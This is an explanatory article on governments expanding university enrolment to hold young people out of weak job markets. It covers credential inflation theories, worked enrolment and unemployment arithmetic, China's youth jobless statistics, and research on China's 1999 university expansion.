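# Expanding university enrolment to absorb job losses, and whether AI breaks the method

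## The idea of using universities to hold back job seekers

Enrolment expansion, a rise in the number of people higher education admits, is one way governments respond to a shortage of jobs. It can also happen without a policy, because some young people stay in education or go back to it when vacancies dry up. Either way, further study delays their entry into the labour market. This delay, called deferral, keeps them out of a weak job market until it can take them. A school-leaver who starts a four-year degree in a bad year will look for a job four years later, and in the meantime does not compete with anyone who has just lost one.

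A drawback of the arrangement is that if many people come back with degrees and the number of jobs that call for one has not grown, employers can start asking for degrees in jobs that school-leavers used to fill. Sociologists were writing about this in the 1970s. The newer claim is that artificial intelligence breaks the method itself by making the skills that degrees certify less valuable. Students would wait for jobs that never return, then graduate with a certificate that employers no longer trust. This combines a claim about the demand for graduates with a claim about degrees, and either could be true without the other.

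### Who counts as unemployed

The labour force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The unemployed are people without a job who are available for work and looking for it, and the unemployment rate is their share of the labour force, not of the whole population. The participation rate is the share of working-age people who are in the labour force.

Take three friends who left school together. Ana works in a café, Ben sends out applications every week, and Chloe studies full time and wants no job for now. Two of the three are in the labour force, so participation is two-thirds, and since one of those two has no job, the unemployment rate is 50%. Now Ben gives up the search and enrols on Chloe's course. Unemployment among the three falls to zero, participation falls to one-third, and nobody has hired anybody. (Had Ben enrolled but kept looking for weekend work, he would still count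 as unemployed. Only students who are not job hunting leave the count.)

In the debate about graduates, underemployment means working in a job that does not normally need a degree, as when a history graduate stacks supermarket shelves. Statistical offices also use the word for part-timers who want more hours. Graduates in jobs that do not need a degree count as employed, so a country can have many of them and still have low graduate unemployment.

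The degree premium is the amount by which graduates out-earn people without a degree. If a thirty-year-old graduate earns 3,000 a month and a neighbour of the same age who left after school earns 2,400, the premium is 600, or 25%. This gap can widen because pay falls for people without degrees. The premium can therefore stay high while graduates move into worse jobs, provided that they push people without degrees into even worse ones.

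Economists have two main explanations of why a premium exists. One is human capital, the productive skill that schooling adds to a person. A nursing student, for example, learns to calculate a dose. Freeman (1978), in *Declino del valore economico dell’istruzione superiore nel sistema sociale americano*, treated education as an investment in human capital and argued that the return on it was falling for Americans. The other explanation is signalling, the use of a degree to show an ability that the person already had but that employers cannot see directly. A bank that hires a classics graduate as a trainee has no use for her Latin, but her degree is evidence that she learns fast and finishes what she starts.

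Most degrees probably both add skill and signal ability to employers, but the difference matters a good deal when enrolment is used to delay job seeking. If the years at university add skill, the country gains a more skilled workforce, even if the jobs arrive late. If they only add a signal, the same people compete for the same jobs a few years later with better credentials.

Credential inflation is a rise in the qualification needed to get a given job, without a matching change in what the job requires. For example, a dental practice that once asked its receptionist for a school certificate now asks for a bachelor's degree, though the work is the same. *The Credentialized Society*, part of an online sociology textbook from LibreTexts, instead defines it as a credential losing value because too many potential employees hold it. The two usually occur together, but the first definition is stricter.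 If the receptionist now also runs the practice's accounts, the employer may have a reason to ask for a degree, and the change no longer counts as inflation under that definition.

### Three accounts of why degrees lose value

The British sociologist Ronald Dore gave the complaint its best-known name in *The Diploma Disease* (1976). He had in mind Japan and also Sri Lanka, where unemployment among educated young people was acute by 1971. Times Higher Education's *The diploma disease is becoming a pandemic* summarises his thesis that the later a government begins to modernise its country, the more widely employers select by certificate, the faster qualifications inflate, and the more schooling turns into preparation for exams. The article offers some support for this, noting that today's developing countries send far more of their young people to university than countries with similar income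 per head once did. It also warns that reality is messier than the hypothesis suggests.

Four years later, Dore (1980) narrowed his criticism in *The Diploma Disease Revisited*. He distinguished credentials that are relevant to a vocation from tests of general schooling that employers use to screen for ability, and argued that the screening causes the most serious problems. In the terms set out above, the trouble lies mainly with degrees that work as signals. He added that much depends on how bureaucratic employment is and whether a country has a centralised examination system, so the effects may differ between countries.

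Fred Hirsch, an economist, examined the problem in rich countries in *Social Limits to Growth*, also published in 1976. He used the term "positional goods" for things whose worth to one person depends on how many others have them, and he put education partly in this class. Standing on tiptoe at a parade gives the first person a better view, but it stops working once the whole crowd does it. Similarly, to the extent that a degree serves to get its holder ahead of other applicants, more degrees cannot put everyone ahead, yet each person still has to get one to avoid falling behind. Credential inflation can therefore happen even when each student who stays on is making a sensible choice.

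The American sociologist Collins (1979) connected education with unemployment in *The Credential Society*. He thought that people learn nearly all job skills at work, and that schooling mattered to the economy because it helped deal with surplus labour. By his reckoning, American industry ran at about half of full capacity and needed fewer and fewer workers. Education helped by adding to public spending, of which it made up 7.5% of gross national product in 1975, and by keeping many people occupied as students. The 9.7 million students in colleges and universities would alone have added 10% to the labour force. That is an upper bound, since many students had part-time jobs and were already counted in the labour force. Even half that increase would have been hard to absorb in 1975, when more than 8% of American workers were unemployed.

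Collins called doing this openly "credential Keynesianism", after the economist John Maynard Keynes, who argued for public spending in slumps. A government would admit that degrees are an artificial currency, encourage schools to issue more of them to make up for weak demand in the economy, and manage the resulting inflation. He believed that governments had been doing this tacitly for some time. He preferred to abolish the currency by ending compulsory schooling and making it illegal for employers to demand formal credentials. Otherwise, he feared, the system would expand until a manual labourer needed four years of college, and every social group would have more schooling but the same rank as before.

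How much of Collins's argument one accepts depends on whether one shares his premise that schooling adds almost no skill. If engineers and nurses do learn their trade at university, their degrees reflect real skill, and a government that issues more degrees in a slump is doing more than keeping people busy. Few economists would agree with Collins entirely. But the mechanism he describes doesn't depend on the premise, because students are out of the labour market whether or not they are learning anything.

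### The parking lot and the reservoir

Italians had much the same argument in the 1970s. One view was that the university was a *parcheggio*, a parking lot where students were left until a place opened up elsewhere. This parking thesis became sociological folklore during that decade, so it is hard to credit to any one author. The worry behind it was older. The historian Cavazza (2026), in *Radiografia di una generazione*, dates post-war complaints about an excess of graduates to 1946, and describes how the student revolt of 1968 revived a quarrel over whether universities were creating an "intellectual proletariat". The standard history of the subject, Barbagli (1982), *Educating for unemployment*, first appeared in Italian in 1974 and begins in 1859.

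"Parking lot" describes what the university expansion did better than why it happened, because there is little evidence that anyone intended it to hold back job seekers. *Italian graduates' employability in times of economic crisis* (Rostan and Stan, 2017) lists the causes given by scholars who blame the expansion for the surplus of graduates: rising family incomes, pressure from poorer groups for access, middle-class families' wish to keep their lead, and the actions of the state and academics. Only the state could have been running a labour-market policy, and it had other reasons for opening the universities.

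In 1977 Italy's labour minister, Tina Anselmi, came out in favour of abolishing the legal value of degrees, the official standing that makes a degree a formal requirement for, for instance, posts in the public service. Cavazza records that she wanted to bring young people face to face with reality. Her proposal was milder than the abolition Collins would propose two years later. By December 1988, the education minister, Giovanni Galloni, was complaining that Italy had too few graduates and might have to bring them in from abroad. A minister's speech is not a measurement of demand, but this reversal within eleven years suggests that the surplus of students parked in universities in 1977 may not have been permanent.

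Chinese commentators use a kinder image, the 蓄水池 (*xùshuǐchí*), or reservoir, which holds labour back in a flood and releases it when the economy needs it. The phrase has no clear author or date, and readers should not take it for the official wording of China's 1999 decision to expand its universities. According to Asia Society's *How the Asian Financial Crisis Led to China’s Massive Graduate Unemployment*, the thinking that year was that larger intakes would raise spending and create jobs, while keeping young people off the market for a few years and so leaving openings for workers laid off by state-owned firms. This reasoning includes both parts of Collins's argument, the spending and the absorption of job seekers.

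The comparison with a reservoir overstates how much control the method gives over timing. An engineer can choose when to release water, but students graduate on a date set years earlier by the length of their course, whatever the state of the job market. The only way to hold them back longer is to persuade them to take another degree.

### What the method needs in order to work

For enrolment to absorb a loss of jobs, and not merely postpone it, four things have to be true:

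1. People accept deferral.
2. Someone pays for it.
3. Demand for graduates recovers or grows before the students finish.
4. The degree still counts with employers when its holder comes back.

People generally do accept putting off work during a slump. The economists Ayllón and Nollenberger used household survey data from 28 European countries around the recession that began in 2008, and found that school enrolment rose with unemployment and that people who had left education became more likely to return. But people can become less willing to do this when the rewards of a degree shrink. Collins pointed to American men aged 18 and 19, whose attendance at colleges and universities fell from 54% in 1970 to 50% in 1975 as degrees lost value. The end of the military draft in those years complicates his example, because men had also used college to put off military service. Women's attendance rose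 over the same period.

Keeping job seekers in university costs more than tuition. Students also have living expenses, and they give up whatever they could have earned, which in a slump may be little but is seldom nothing. Governments have to pay when tax revenue is weakest. Families must cover what public money does not, and some cannot. Ayllón and Nollenberger found that young people from low-income households were less likely to enter tertiary study when unemployment rose, so the policy gives the least protection to the poorest.

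Whether demand returns in time depends on what caused the shortage. Three or four years is often long enough after an ordinary recession, but it was not in Italy after 2008. Eurostat figures cited by Rostan and Stan show that the employment rate of graduates aged 25 to 29 fell from 61.3% in 2008 to 50.2% in 2013, so a student who enrolled to wait out the crisis would have graduated into a worse job market. Part of the fall may itself be due to deferral, since graduates who continue studying full time count as not employed. One explanation Rostan and Stan discuss is that Italy has many small, family-owned firms that use mature technology and offer relatively few professional posts, which waiting out a recession would not change.

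The method depends on employers valuing degrees, but enrolling more students can reduce that value. The Dalian economists 唐 and 张 (2006) reasoned that if degrees work only as signals, expansion raises job requirements and leads people to pursue more education than they need. Even allowing that degrees also build skills, they expected the bachelor's degree to become less useful for telling applicants apart. Abler students would then try to distinguish themselves through postgraduate study, a more famous university or a special certificate. Each round of this keeps more people out of the labour market for longer, as a worried government wanted, but makes the next round more expensive.

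AI mainly affects the last two conditions. If AI systems take over the routine writing, analysis, coding and clerical tasks that employers usually give to new graduates, demand for graduates may not recover within the length of a degree course. If the same systems can also write students' essays and do the work those essays were training them for, employers may have less reason to treat a degree as proof of skill or ability.

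## How enrolment delays entry into work, in numbers

How many people a university expansion keeps out of the job market depends mainly on how many extra students it admits each year and how long they stay. Suppose 1,000,000 people in a country leave school every year and start work or look for it. Expecting a job shortage, the government adds 200,000 places a year on four-year degree courses, and school-leavers fill all of them.

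In year 1, 200,000 extra people go to university instead of the job market, and entry falls from 1,000,000 to 800,000. The same happens in years 2, 3 and 4, because none of the extra students has graduated yet. By then 800,000 people are studying who would otherwise be working or looking for work. In year 5 the first 200,000 graduate as another 200,000 enrol, so entry returns to 1,000,000 and stays there. The country still has 800,000 people out of the labour force and still pays for their courses.

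Suppose jobs have not come back by year 5 and the government wants to keep entry into work at 800,000. It now has to offset the 200,000 returning graduates and hold back another 200,000 people, which takes 400,000 extra places a year. When these larger groups begin to graduate in year 9, the extra intake has to rise to 600,000. If this continued, every school-leaver in the country would have to enrol by year 17.

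Closing the extra places in year 5 raises the number of people entering work to 1,200,000 a year for four years, 50% more than during the expansion. Four groups of 200,000 extra students graduate one after another, with no new extra students to offset them.

| Policy | Years | Extra students admitted each year | Extra graduates arriving each year | People entering the labour force each year | People held back at the end of the period |
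|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three policies | 1–4 | 200,000 | 0 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Extra places stay at 200,000 | 5–8 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 | 800,000 |
| Extra places grow to keep entry down | 5–8 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Extra places grow to keep entry down | 9–12 | 600,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Extra places end in year 5 | 5–8 | 0 | 200,000 | 1,200,000 | 0 |

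The number of people held back equals the extra annual intake multiplied by the length of the course in years. Here that is 200,000 × 4 = 800,000. The same number of places on a two-year master's would hold back 400,000. The total held back builds up until the first students finish, then settles at the level this formula gives.

The example assumes that all students finish on time. If a quarter of them dropped out after one year, the average stay would be 3.25 years and the expansion would hold back 650,000 people. It also assumes that everyone on the new courses would otherwise have entered the labour force, which is hard to check because enrolment in many countries was already rising. The Economic Policy Institute's *In recession's wake, many young adults out of work* estimated that more than a million people under 25 were missing from the US labour force after 2007, but argued that they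 were not "sheltering in school", because enrolment had been rising for decades before the recession. To measure deferral, one has to compare enrolment with its earlier trend, not just with its level in the last year before a downturn.

The assumption that students neither work nor look for work is the least realistic one. In 2023, according to EU Reporter's *A quarter of young people employed while in education* (2024), 25.7% of Europeans aged 15 to 29 in formal education had jobs and 2.9% were looking for one, leaving 71.4% outside the labour force. At that rate, the 800,000 extra students would remove only about 571,000 people from the labour force. In the Netherlands, where 74.5% of students worked, the figure would be about 204,000 at most. In Romania, where 2.3% worked, the simple rule would be nearly right. These shares include schoolchildren, so they probably understate how many university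 students work. But a student with a Saturday job fills far fewer hours of work than a full-time employee.

### Why the unemployment rate falls

Ben's enrolment lowered the unemployment rate among the three friends, and deferral can do the same for a whole country. Suppose a country has 25 million young people, of whom 8.5 million have jobs and 1.5 million are looking for one. Its youth labour force is 10 million and its youth unemployment rate is 15%. If 800,000 of the job seekers enrol and stop looking, 700,000 people are unemployed in a labour force of 9.2 million. The rate drops to 7.6%, although the number of young people with jobs is still 8.5 million.

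The result is less certain if the new students had jobs. If 800,000 workers leave for university and employers do not replace them, 1.5 million people are still unemployed in a smaller labour force, so the unemployment rate rises to 16.3%. If employers replace them with unemployed people, the rate again falls to 7.6%.

A shrinking labour force can therefore distort the rate in either direction. Eurostat's *Youth unemployment* (2023) describes an alternative, the youth unemployment ratio, which divides the unemployed by all young people, including those outside the labour force. In the example, the ratio stays at 6% if workers leave and employers do not replace them, but it falls to 2.8% when job seekers enrol, because they are no longer unemployed. The share of young people who have jobs is a better check on deferral, because it stays at 34% when the job seekers enrol.

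The broader count in international definitions also misses many of these students. The International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS), which sets the standards, defines the "potential labour force" as people who want work and could start but are not looking, and people who are looking but cannot start yet. Someone who enrolled full time after failing to find a job will often be neither looking nor able to start. The ICLS calls those who would still like a job "willing non-jobseekers" and leaves them out of the potential labour force.

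The North Carolina Department of Commerce (2014) considered the ordinary unemployment rate a valid measure of how weak the job market was. It found that most of the growth in young people outside the state's labour force came from those who did not want a job at the time, including full-time students. That reasoning works for students who would have enrolled anyway. But students who enrolled because nobody was hiring may also say they don't want a job now, so the survey question does not separate the two groups.

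### China's youth unemployment rate

Some students also look for work, which complicates unemployment statistics, and in 2023 China changed its figures because of them. The National Bureau of Statistics had been surveying unemployment by age since 2018, and in May 2023 the rate for people aged 16 to 24 in urban areas was 20.8%. *China’s Jobless Rate Stays Flat in May as Employment Stabilizes* (Tong, 2023) reported that the age group had 96 million people, most of them students, with about 33 million in the job market and 6 million looking for work. These counts are rough, since a rate of 20.8% implies that nearly 7 million were looking for work. About one in five of those in the job market was unemployed, but only about 7% of the whole age group.

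In June youth unemployment reached 21.3%, which Caixin's *China’s Youth Unemployment Hits Another Record High at 21.3%* (2023) described as the third record in three months and more than four times the rate for all urban workers. On 15 August, when the July figure was due, the bureau suspended the series. *NBS suspends release of youth unemployment rate* (Cheng, 2023) quoted the bureau's spokesman, Fu Linghui, as saying that the public disagreed about whether to include students before they graduate. He added that young people now stay in education longer, so the bureau also needed to study whether to extend the age range. The timing led many observers to suspect that the bureau was hiding bad news.

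The bureau resumed publication on 17 January 2024 with a rate of 14.9% for December 2023, which excluded students. At a press conference reported by Kankanews, the bureau's head, Kang Yi, said that urban 16- to 24-year-olds included nearly 62 million students and about 34 million others. Kang said that students' main task was to study, and that including them mixed those who wanted part-time work with young people who needed a job after leaving education. The bureau also began publishing a rate for people aged 25 to 29, again without students, because many graduates are still settling into work at 24. That rate was 6.1%.

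The drop from 21.3% to 14.9% does not show that the job market improved by that much, because the second figure excludes students and the two come from different times of year. Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024) reported economists' caution that the new number was hard to assess without past data on the same basis. Large numbers of graduates start looking for work each summer, and *China's youth unemployment rate rises as college graduates seek jobs* (Li, 2026) reports that the rate excluding students rose three points in a single month to 17.9% in July 2026.

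Leaving students out lowers the unemployment rate only if unemployment is higher among students in the labour force than among other young people. Under the old method, an Associated Press report in Newsday (2024) explained, students who worked at least one hour a week counted as employed, and those who wanted a job but could not find one counted as unemployed. In the European figures above, 2.9 of every 28.6 students in the labour force were unemployed, or about 10%. If Chinese students had had a similar rate, excluding them from an overall rate of more than 20% would have raised it. Perhaps many of the Chinese students in the labour force were in their final year and looking for a first job, but the published totals do not show whether this was so.

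The bureau could probably settle it, because its survey form records enough to calculate the rate both ways. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' *劳动力调查制度主要内容* (2025), the form records whether a person is a full-time student, has worked in the past week and has looked for a job. The United States includes students who work or look for work in its main rate and publishes a separate rate for people not enrolled in school. That separate rate was 8.9% for ages 20 to 24 in September 2026, according to FRED's *Unemployment Rate* (2026).

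Enrolling more people lowers China's new unemployment rate more than it lowered the old one, because the new rate excludes all students, including those looking for work.

Neither version includes young people who are not studying and have given up looking for work. *New Statistics amid Youth Employment Crisis?*, a post by Gus Tsz-kit Chan on the site of the German university FAU, cites the economist Zhang Dandan's estimate that including them would have raised the rate to 46.5% in March 2023. This is best read as an upper limit, since some of them may not have wanted a job.

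### When waiting pays for the student

The calculation for a student who puts off work to study differs from the government's. Suppose a 22-year-old finishes a first degree in a slump. Normal graduate pay is 40,000 a year and, for simplicity, stays flat throughout a career. A graduate who starts work in the slump earns 10% less than this in the first year, 9% less in the second, and so on, until the gap closes in the eleventh. This lasting loss from a bad start is called scarring, and real estimates of its size vary. In this example it totals 22,000 (4,000 + 3,600 + 3,200 + ... + 400), or a little over six months' normal pay.

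If he takes a two-year master's instead, he gives up the 36,000 and 36,400 that he would have earned in those years even in the slump, 72,400 in total. If the job market has recovered when he finishes, he avoids 14,400 of the 22,000 lost to scarring. The other 7,600 falls in the two years he spends studying and is already reflected in the lower pay he gives up. The master's therefore leaves him 58,000 worse off before tuition, or 78,000 with tuition of 10,000 a year.

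Higher pay after the master's has to make up the difference. Spread over a forty-year career, 78,000 is 1,950 a year, so the degree has to raise his pay by about 5% throughout. But money later is worth less to him than money now, and if he discounts future pay at 3% a year, the raise has to be nearly 9%. A master's that teaches something employers will pay for could well do that, but one taken only to wait out the slump may not.

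The risk of joblessness lowers the expected cost of studying, because a person who cannot find work gives up no pay by studying. If he expected to be out of work for half of the two years, he would give up only 36,200, and the premium he needs (before discounting) would fall from about 5% to 2.6%. But joblessness alone is rarely enough to make the master's pay off. With no premium and free tuition, he would have to expect to spend about 80% of the two years out of work to break even. With no premium and tuition of 20,000, he would not break even even if he expected to be out of work for the full two years, unless joblessness also reduced his later pay by more than the example assumes.

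If the slump outlasts the course and he graduates into equally bad conditions, he has only delayed his whole career by two years, which costs him exactly two years of normal pay, 80,000, plus tuition. A longer course makes it more likely that the slump will be over, but leaves less scarring to avoid. A school-leaver facing the same pay and the same losses would give up 146,400 over a four-year degree and avoid only 8,400 of later losses. A first degree pays off mainly because its premium is usually much larger than that of two extra years of study.

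These sums help explain why people do not always enrol when jobs are scarce. PPIC's *Young Californians May Be Choosing Work over School* (2023) found that more young Californians chose school over work in the recession that began in 2007, but that the opposite happened in the COVID recession. The share of 16- to 19-year-olds in school fell from 80% in 2019 to 75% in 2023, and the paper cites rising pay in entry-level jobs as one significant reason. Higher pay makes study more expensive, even if tuition does not change, because students give up more earnings.

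Applications to full-time MBA programmes, one of the most expensive ways to wait out a weak job market, fell in 2026. *The MBA may have just peaked* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a 27% drop for the class of 2028. *Not even an MBA can save Gen Z and they know it* (Fore, 2026) puts the fall at American business schools at 25% and links it to dimmer job prospects, although graduates of top programmes still earned median base salaries of at least $175,000. MBA students have usually worked for a few years, so they would be giving up an established salary, and perhaps a job that would be hard to replace if employers were still not hiring two years later.

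## China's university expansion from 1999

China began one of the largest university expansions in history in 1999, partly because its leaders hoped it would keep young people out of a bad job market. Annual admissions to higher education rose from 1.08 million students in 1998 to about 5.5 million in 2006. Because the increase was sudden and far larger in some provinces than in others, economists can compare the young people it affected with those it did not. They still disagree about whether the expansion raised or lowered graduate unemployment in its first years.

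### The decision

During the 1990s China privatised many of its state-owned firms, which laid off millions of workers. The government relied on fast growth to create new jobs for them. Then the Asian financial crisis of 1997 weakened demand for Chinese exports, and export growth fell from 17.3% in 1996 to 0.5% in 1998, according to Asia Society. In Indonesia the crisis fuelled student protests that ended President Suharto's three decades in power, and some analysts wondered whether something similar would happen in China.

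In late 1998 President Jiang Zemin said that spending at home would have to make up for the lost exports. Tang Min, an economist at the Asian Development Bank, suggested that families could spend their savings on university. *Uncontrolled Enrollment Expansion* (Bumpas, 2014) describes the proposal he published with Zuo Xiaolei in February 1999. The plan would double the number of university students from 2 million to 4 million within three or four years and charge the new students 10,000 yuan a year, four to six times the 1998 fee. Tang expected this to bring in about 100 billion yuan of extra spending and add half a percentage point to national output. It would also delay school-leavers' entry into the job market, which he thought could cut unemployment by as much as a third. He warned against rushing the expansion.

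The Ministry of Education, whose policy until then had been "stable development", opposed the idea. Gong and Li (2010), in *Seeking Excellence in the Move to a Mass System*, trace its caution partly to memories of the Great Leap Forward, the disastrous economic campaign of the late 1950s. Ji Baocheng, the head of the ministry's planning department, had argued for years that if enrolment grew too quickly, students would expect elite jobs that the economy could not provide. He set up a research team at Peking University to study whether Tang's proposal was feasible. The team reported in early June 1999, after the top leaders had made up their minds.

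The government expanded the 1999 intake in two steps. Early in the year it planned to admit about 220,000 more students than in 1998, a rise of 20%. Gong and Li date the decision to go much further to a meeting that the prime minister, Zhu Rongji, chaired in early May. On 24 June, with the authority of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's highest body, the government announced that the increase would be about 500,000, or 47%. Over the previous five years the intake had grown by little more than 3% a year. Li and Xing (2010), in *China's Higher Education Expansion and its Labor Market Consequences*, point out that the entrance exam took place in early July, so candidates had almost no time to change their plans. This helps researchers, because few of the young people who gained a place in 1999 can have prepared for the expansion.

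### Why the leaders wanted it

The political scientist Qinghua Wang reconstructed these months in a 2014 study in *The China Journal*, using newly available documents and memoirs. Wang called the decision "strikingly irregular" because the Standing Committee overrode the ministry that normally made education policy. He concluded that the leaders acted to protect the Party's rule. Their fear of unrest explains the haste, but the other motives were also real and had different results.

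Raising consumer spending was the easiest aim to achieve. *China's "Great Leap" in Higher Education* (Zhao and Sheng, 2008) reports that total spending on higher education rose from 59.8 billion yuan in 1998 to 158.3 billion in 2002. The increase was close to the extra 100 billion that Tang had predicted, although his figure also counted spending in related industries. About 40 billion of the increase was government money. Families paid much of the rest, and some probably cut back on other things to pay for it, which would have reduced the boost to the economy. *Higher Education Expansion and Labor Market Outcomes for Young College Graduates* (Ou and Zhao, 2016) reports that a year's fees rose from 40% of an urban resident's average disposable income in 1998 to 57% in 2001.

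Deferral also worked, at least in the sense that fewer people were looking for jobs. By autumn 2001, the three enlarged intakes had brought in about 3.2 million more students than if intakes had stayed at their 1998 size. The number kept out of the job market was smaller, because students on the shortest courses had already left and university places would have increased somewhat anyway. It is less clear whether this helped the workers whom state firms had laid off, since 45-year-old machinists and 18-year-old school-leavers rarely apply for the same jobs.

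The remaining motive was to catch up with richer countries in skills. By Zhao and Sheng's figures, 5% of Chinese of university age were in higher education in 1995, compared with 41% in Japan and 52% in South Korea. A University of Nottingham briefing describes the expansion as a response to demand for graduates in a fast-growing economy, which was also the official explanation. In December 1998, before Tang published his proposal, the government set a target of 15% by 2010. The gap was a good reason to build more universities over a decade, but it cannot explain why the leaders chose to raise admissions by 47% in a single summer, before anyone had finished a feasibility study.

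### Why growth overshot the cap

Expansion did not stop when the crisis passed. The table combines yearly intakes from the National Bureau of Statistics and from Zhao and Sheng.

| Year | New students (millions) | More than in 1998 (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1.1 | – |
| 1999 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 2000 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 2001 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 2002 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| 2003 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 2004 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
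| 2005 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 2006 | 5.5 | 4.4 |

According to *China's Expansion of Higher Education* (Knight, Deng and Li, 2016), university intake in 2008 was almost six times that of 1998. China passed its 15% enrolment target in 2002, eight years early.

In 2001 the ministry decided to hold growth to around 5% a year. Bumpas found that its plan for 2002 allowed for only 2.5%, but the intake grew by about 19% that year. The ministry did not bring actual numbers close to its plans until about 2007.

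Wang (2016), in *The "Great Leap Forward" in Chinese Higher Education, 1999-2005*, explains why local universities ignored the ministry. Chinese universities have a place in the bureaucratic hierarchy, and a university that grew and taught more subjects could move up, giving its officials higher ranks and better perks. Universities also received state funding and fees for each student. So vocational colleges turned themselves into full universities, and universities added dozens of fashionable subjects because their rivals had, an attitude Wang sums up as "Whatever new majors you have, I will have them too".

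The ministry had also given away much of its control. Between 1998 and 2002 the number of institutions run by central ministries and agencies fell from 263 to 111, while the number under local governments rose from 759 to 1,154. Bumpas shows that locally run universities raised their intake by nearly 50% in 1999, compared with about 27% at centrally run ones, where intake grew by only about 1% a year from 2002. Local officials had little reason to hold back, because their superiors judged them mainly on economic growth. By 2001 the average city Party secretary stayed in post for only two and a half years, so their successors would have to deal with the debts. Zhao and Sheng put bank loans to universities at 150–200 billion yuan by 2006, more than the government spent on higher education in any single year.

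Bumpas doubts that universities expanded to make money. He found that the growth of a province's intake was not significantly linked to the province's income, the share of university revenue from fees, or the growth in state funding. He also argued that universities with such debts could not have been making a profit. Wang's explanation is more convincing, because a comparison of whole provinces can easily miss what drives individual universities, and expansion can benefit a university's leaders even if it loses money, as long as they expect the state to repay the loans.

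The overshoot also changed where students studied. Tang had assumed that the well-funded national universities would take most of them, but enrolment there rose only from 1.36 million in 1997 to 1.63 million in 2005, while enrolment at lower-ranking institutions rose from 1.79 million to 11.89 million. Over roughly the same years, the number of students per teacher across all universities rose from fewer than nine to nearly sixteen. Many of the new degrees therefore came from institutions that had grown too fast to teach well, which is a reason to expect employers to pay their holders less, apart from the increase in the number of graduates.

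### Two studies, opposite results

Students who started a four-year degree in 1999 graduated in 2003. Most of the early research relies on the 2005 national sample survey, which covered 1% of the population and was the first large survey to include many of these graduates.

Li, Whalley and Xing (2014), in *China's higher education expansion and unemployment of college graduates*, used the 2000 census as a baseline. Their method, difference-in-differences, compared the change in unemployment among young graduates, who were affected by the expansion, with the change among older graduates, who had left university before it. They found that the expansion raised unemployment among young graduates by 6 to 9 percentage points. The increase was larger inland, especially in the central provinces, than in the big coastal cities. Wu and Zhao (2010) made a similar comparison and put the increase at 3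 to 5 points. They also found that graduates' hourly pay fell by 10%.

Ou and Zhao used the same 2005 survey and found the opposite effect. Their sample was 56,306 young people with urban household registration. Half the birth years covered were old enough to have left school before the expansion, and half were young enough to be affected by it. Ou and Zhao compared provinces that had added many university places per school-leaver with provinces that had added few, rather than comparing young graduates with older ones. The young did slightly better where the expansion was largest, whereas they should have done worst there if it had caused unemployment. The estimated effect of the average national expansion was to lower the chance of being unemployed by about 2 percentage points, and by about 3 points for men. The 2-point estimate is shaky, since it is significant only at the 10% level. Ou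 and Zhao's later paper, *Higher Education Expansion in China, 1999–2003* (2022), added a control for labour demand and again found lower unemployment among men and among college graduates "in the short term".

Both results can be right, because the two methods measure different things. Suppose that 5% of young graduates are unemployed in each of two provinces before the expansion. The first province then adds many university places and the second only a few. Unemployment among young graduates rises to 9% in the first and 11% in the second, while older graduates are unaffected. Comparing young graduates with older ones shows that unemployment rose by about 5 points. Comparing the two provinces shows that it was 2 points lower where the expansion was larger. The second method leaves out anything that affected young people everywhere, such as a nationwide glut of graduates.

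The geography fits this explanation. Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing expanded most for their size, and Li and colleagues found that unemployment rose least in the large coastal cities. Ou and Zhao allowed for differences in growth between provinces, but it is hard to account for everything that makes Shanghai a better place to look for work than an inland province. Graduates also moved between provinces, and about 23% of the 23-year-olds with four-year degrees in the 2005 survey lived in a different province from five years earlier. Any who left a crowded province to find work moved some of its surplus to another.

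Li and colleagues' method has its own weakness, because the expansion changed who became a graduate. A young man who left school at 18 in 1997 might have struggled to find a job. After 1999, a similar young man might get a place at a new local college, graduate and then struggle to find a job. He is no worse off, but he counts as an unemployed graduate instead of an unemployed school-leaver. If the extra students were on average weaker than those who would have got in anyway, graduate unemployment would rise even if nobody's chances of finding work had changed. The method also attributes to the expansion anything else that made it harder for young graduates to find work between 2000 and 2005.

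Li and colleagues' estimate is better for judging whether young graduates as a group had more trouble finding work in the first years, and it shows that they did. Ou and Zhao's comparison is more relevant to whether an individual in a given province was better off because more places were available there, though the effect is small and graduates move, so a precise figure is not warranted.

The studies agree that the expansion lowered young people's pay. Ou and Zhao found that it cut their hourly pay by about 7%, and by about 9% in highly skilled office jobs. They suggest that pay fell because families who had paid heavily for a degree could not afford to let their children wait for a better offer. They also found that the expansion caused about 4 in every 100 young people to leave the labour force, nearly all of them women.

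School-leavers who did not go to university seem to have gained. Li and Xing found that in provinces with more university capacity to expand, pay rose for people with only a high-school education and fell slightly for university graduates. Ou and Zhao also found lower unemployment among high-school graduates, and suggest that the prospect of a university place made pupils study harder. A simpler explanation is that fewer school-leavers were competing for the same jobs, which is what deferral is supposed to achieve.

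### After the first job

The damage to graduates did not last long. Xing, Yang and Li (2018), in *The medium-run effect of China's higher education expansion*, added data from 2010 to the surveys of 2000 and 2005. They again found that the expansion had raised unemployment among new graduates, but the effect shrank over time and had mostly disappeared after five years. Ma (2019), using a survey that ran from 1997 to 2011, found that the expansion also lowered new graduates' pay, but that this loss soon disappeared.

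Knight and colleagues used urban surveys from 2002 to 2008 to follow each year's new graduates over time. Those who had just entered the job market earned less, were more often unemployed and were less likely to have a good job. Graduates who had been working for a few years were largely unaffected. The expansion therefore delayed skilled work for most graduates rather than preventing it. But while the intake kept growing, a larger group faced the same early difficulties each summer.

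In the surveys, Knight and colleagues found that a higher score in the college entrance exam raised pay more among graduates aged 22 to 26 than among employees in general. Employers may have looked for other signs of ability once degrees became common. However, the exam score also decides which university a student attends, so the result may partly reflect better teaching at better universities, and the survey data could not separate the two explanations.

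*Ant Tribe* (2009), by Lian Si, a professor at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, is the best-known account of the graduates who fared worst. Lian described graduates crowded into cheap, often squalid housing on the edges of big cities, unable to find good office jobs but still sure that they would one day have the careers their degrees had led them to expect. Their situation was close to what Ji Baocheng had feared in 1999. Lian called them ants because they were clever and hardworking, lived in colonies, and were "anonymous and underpaid".

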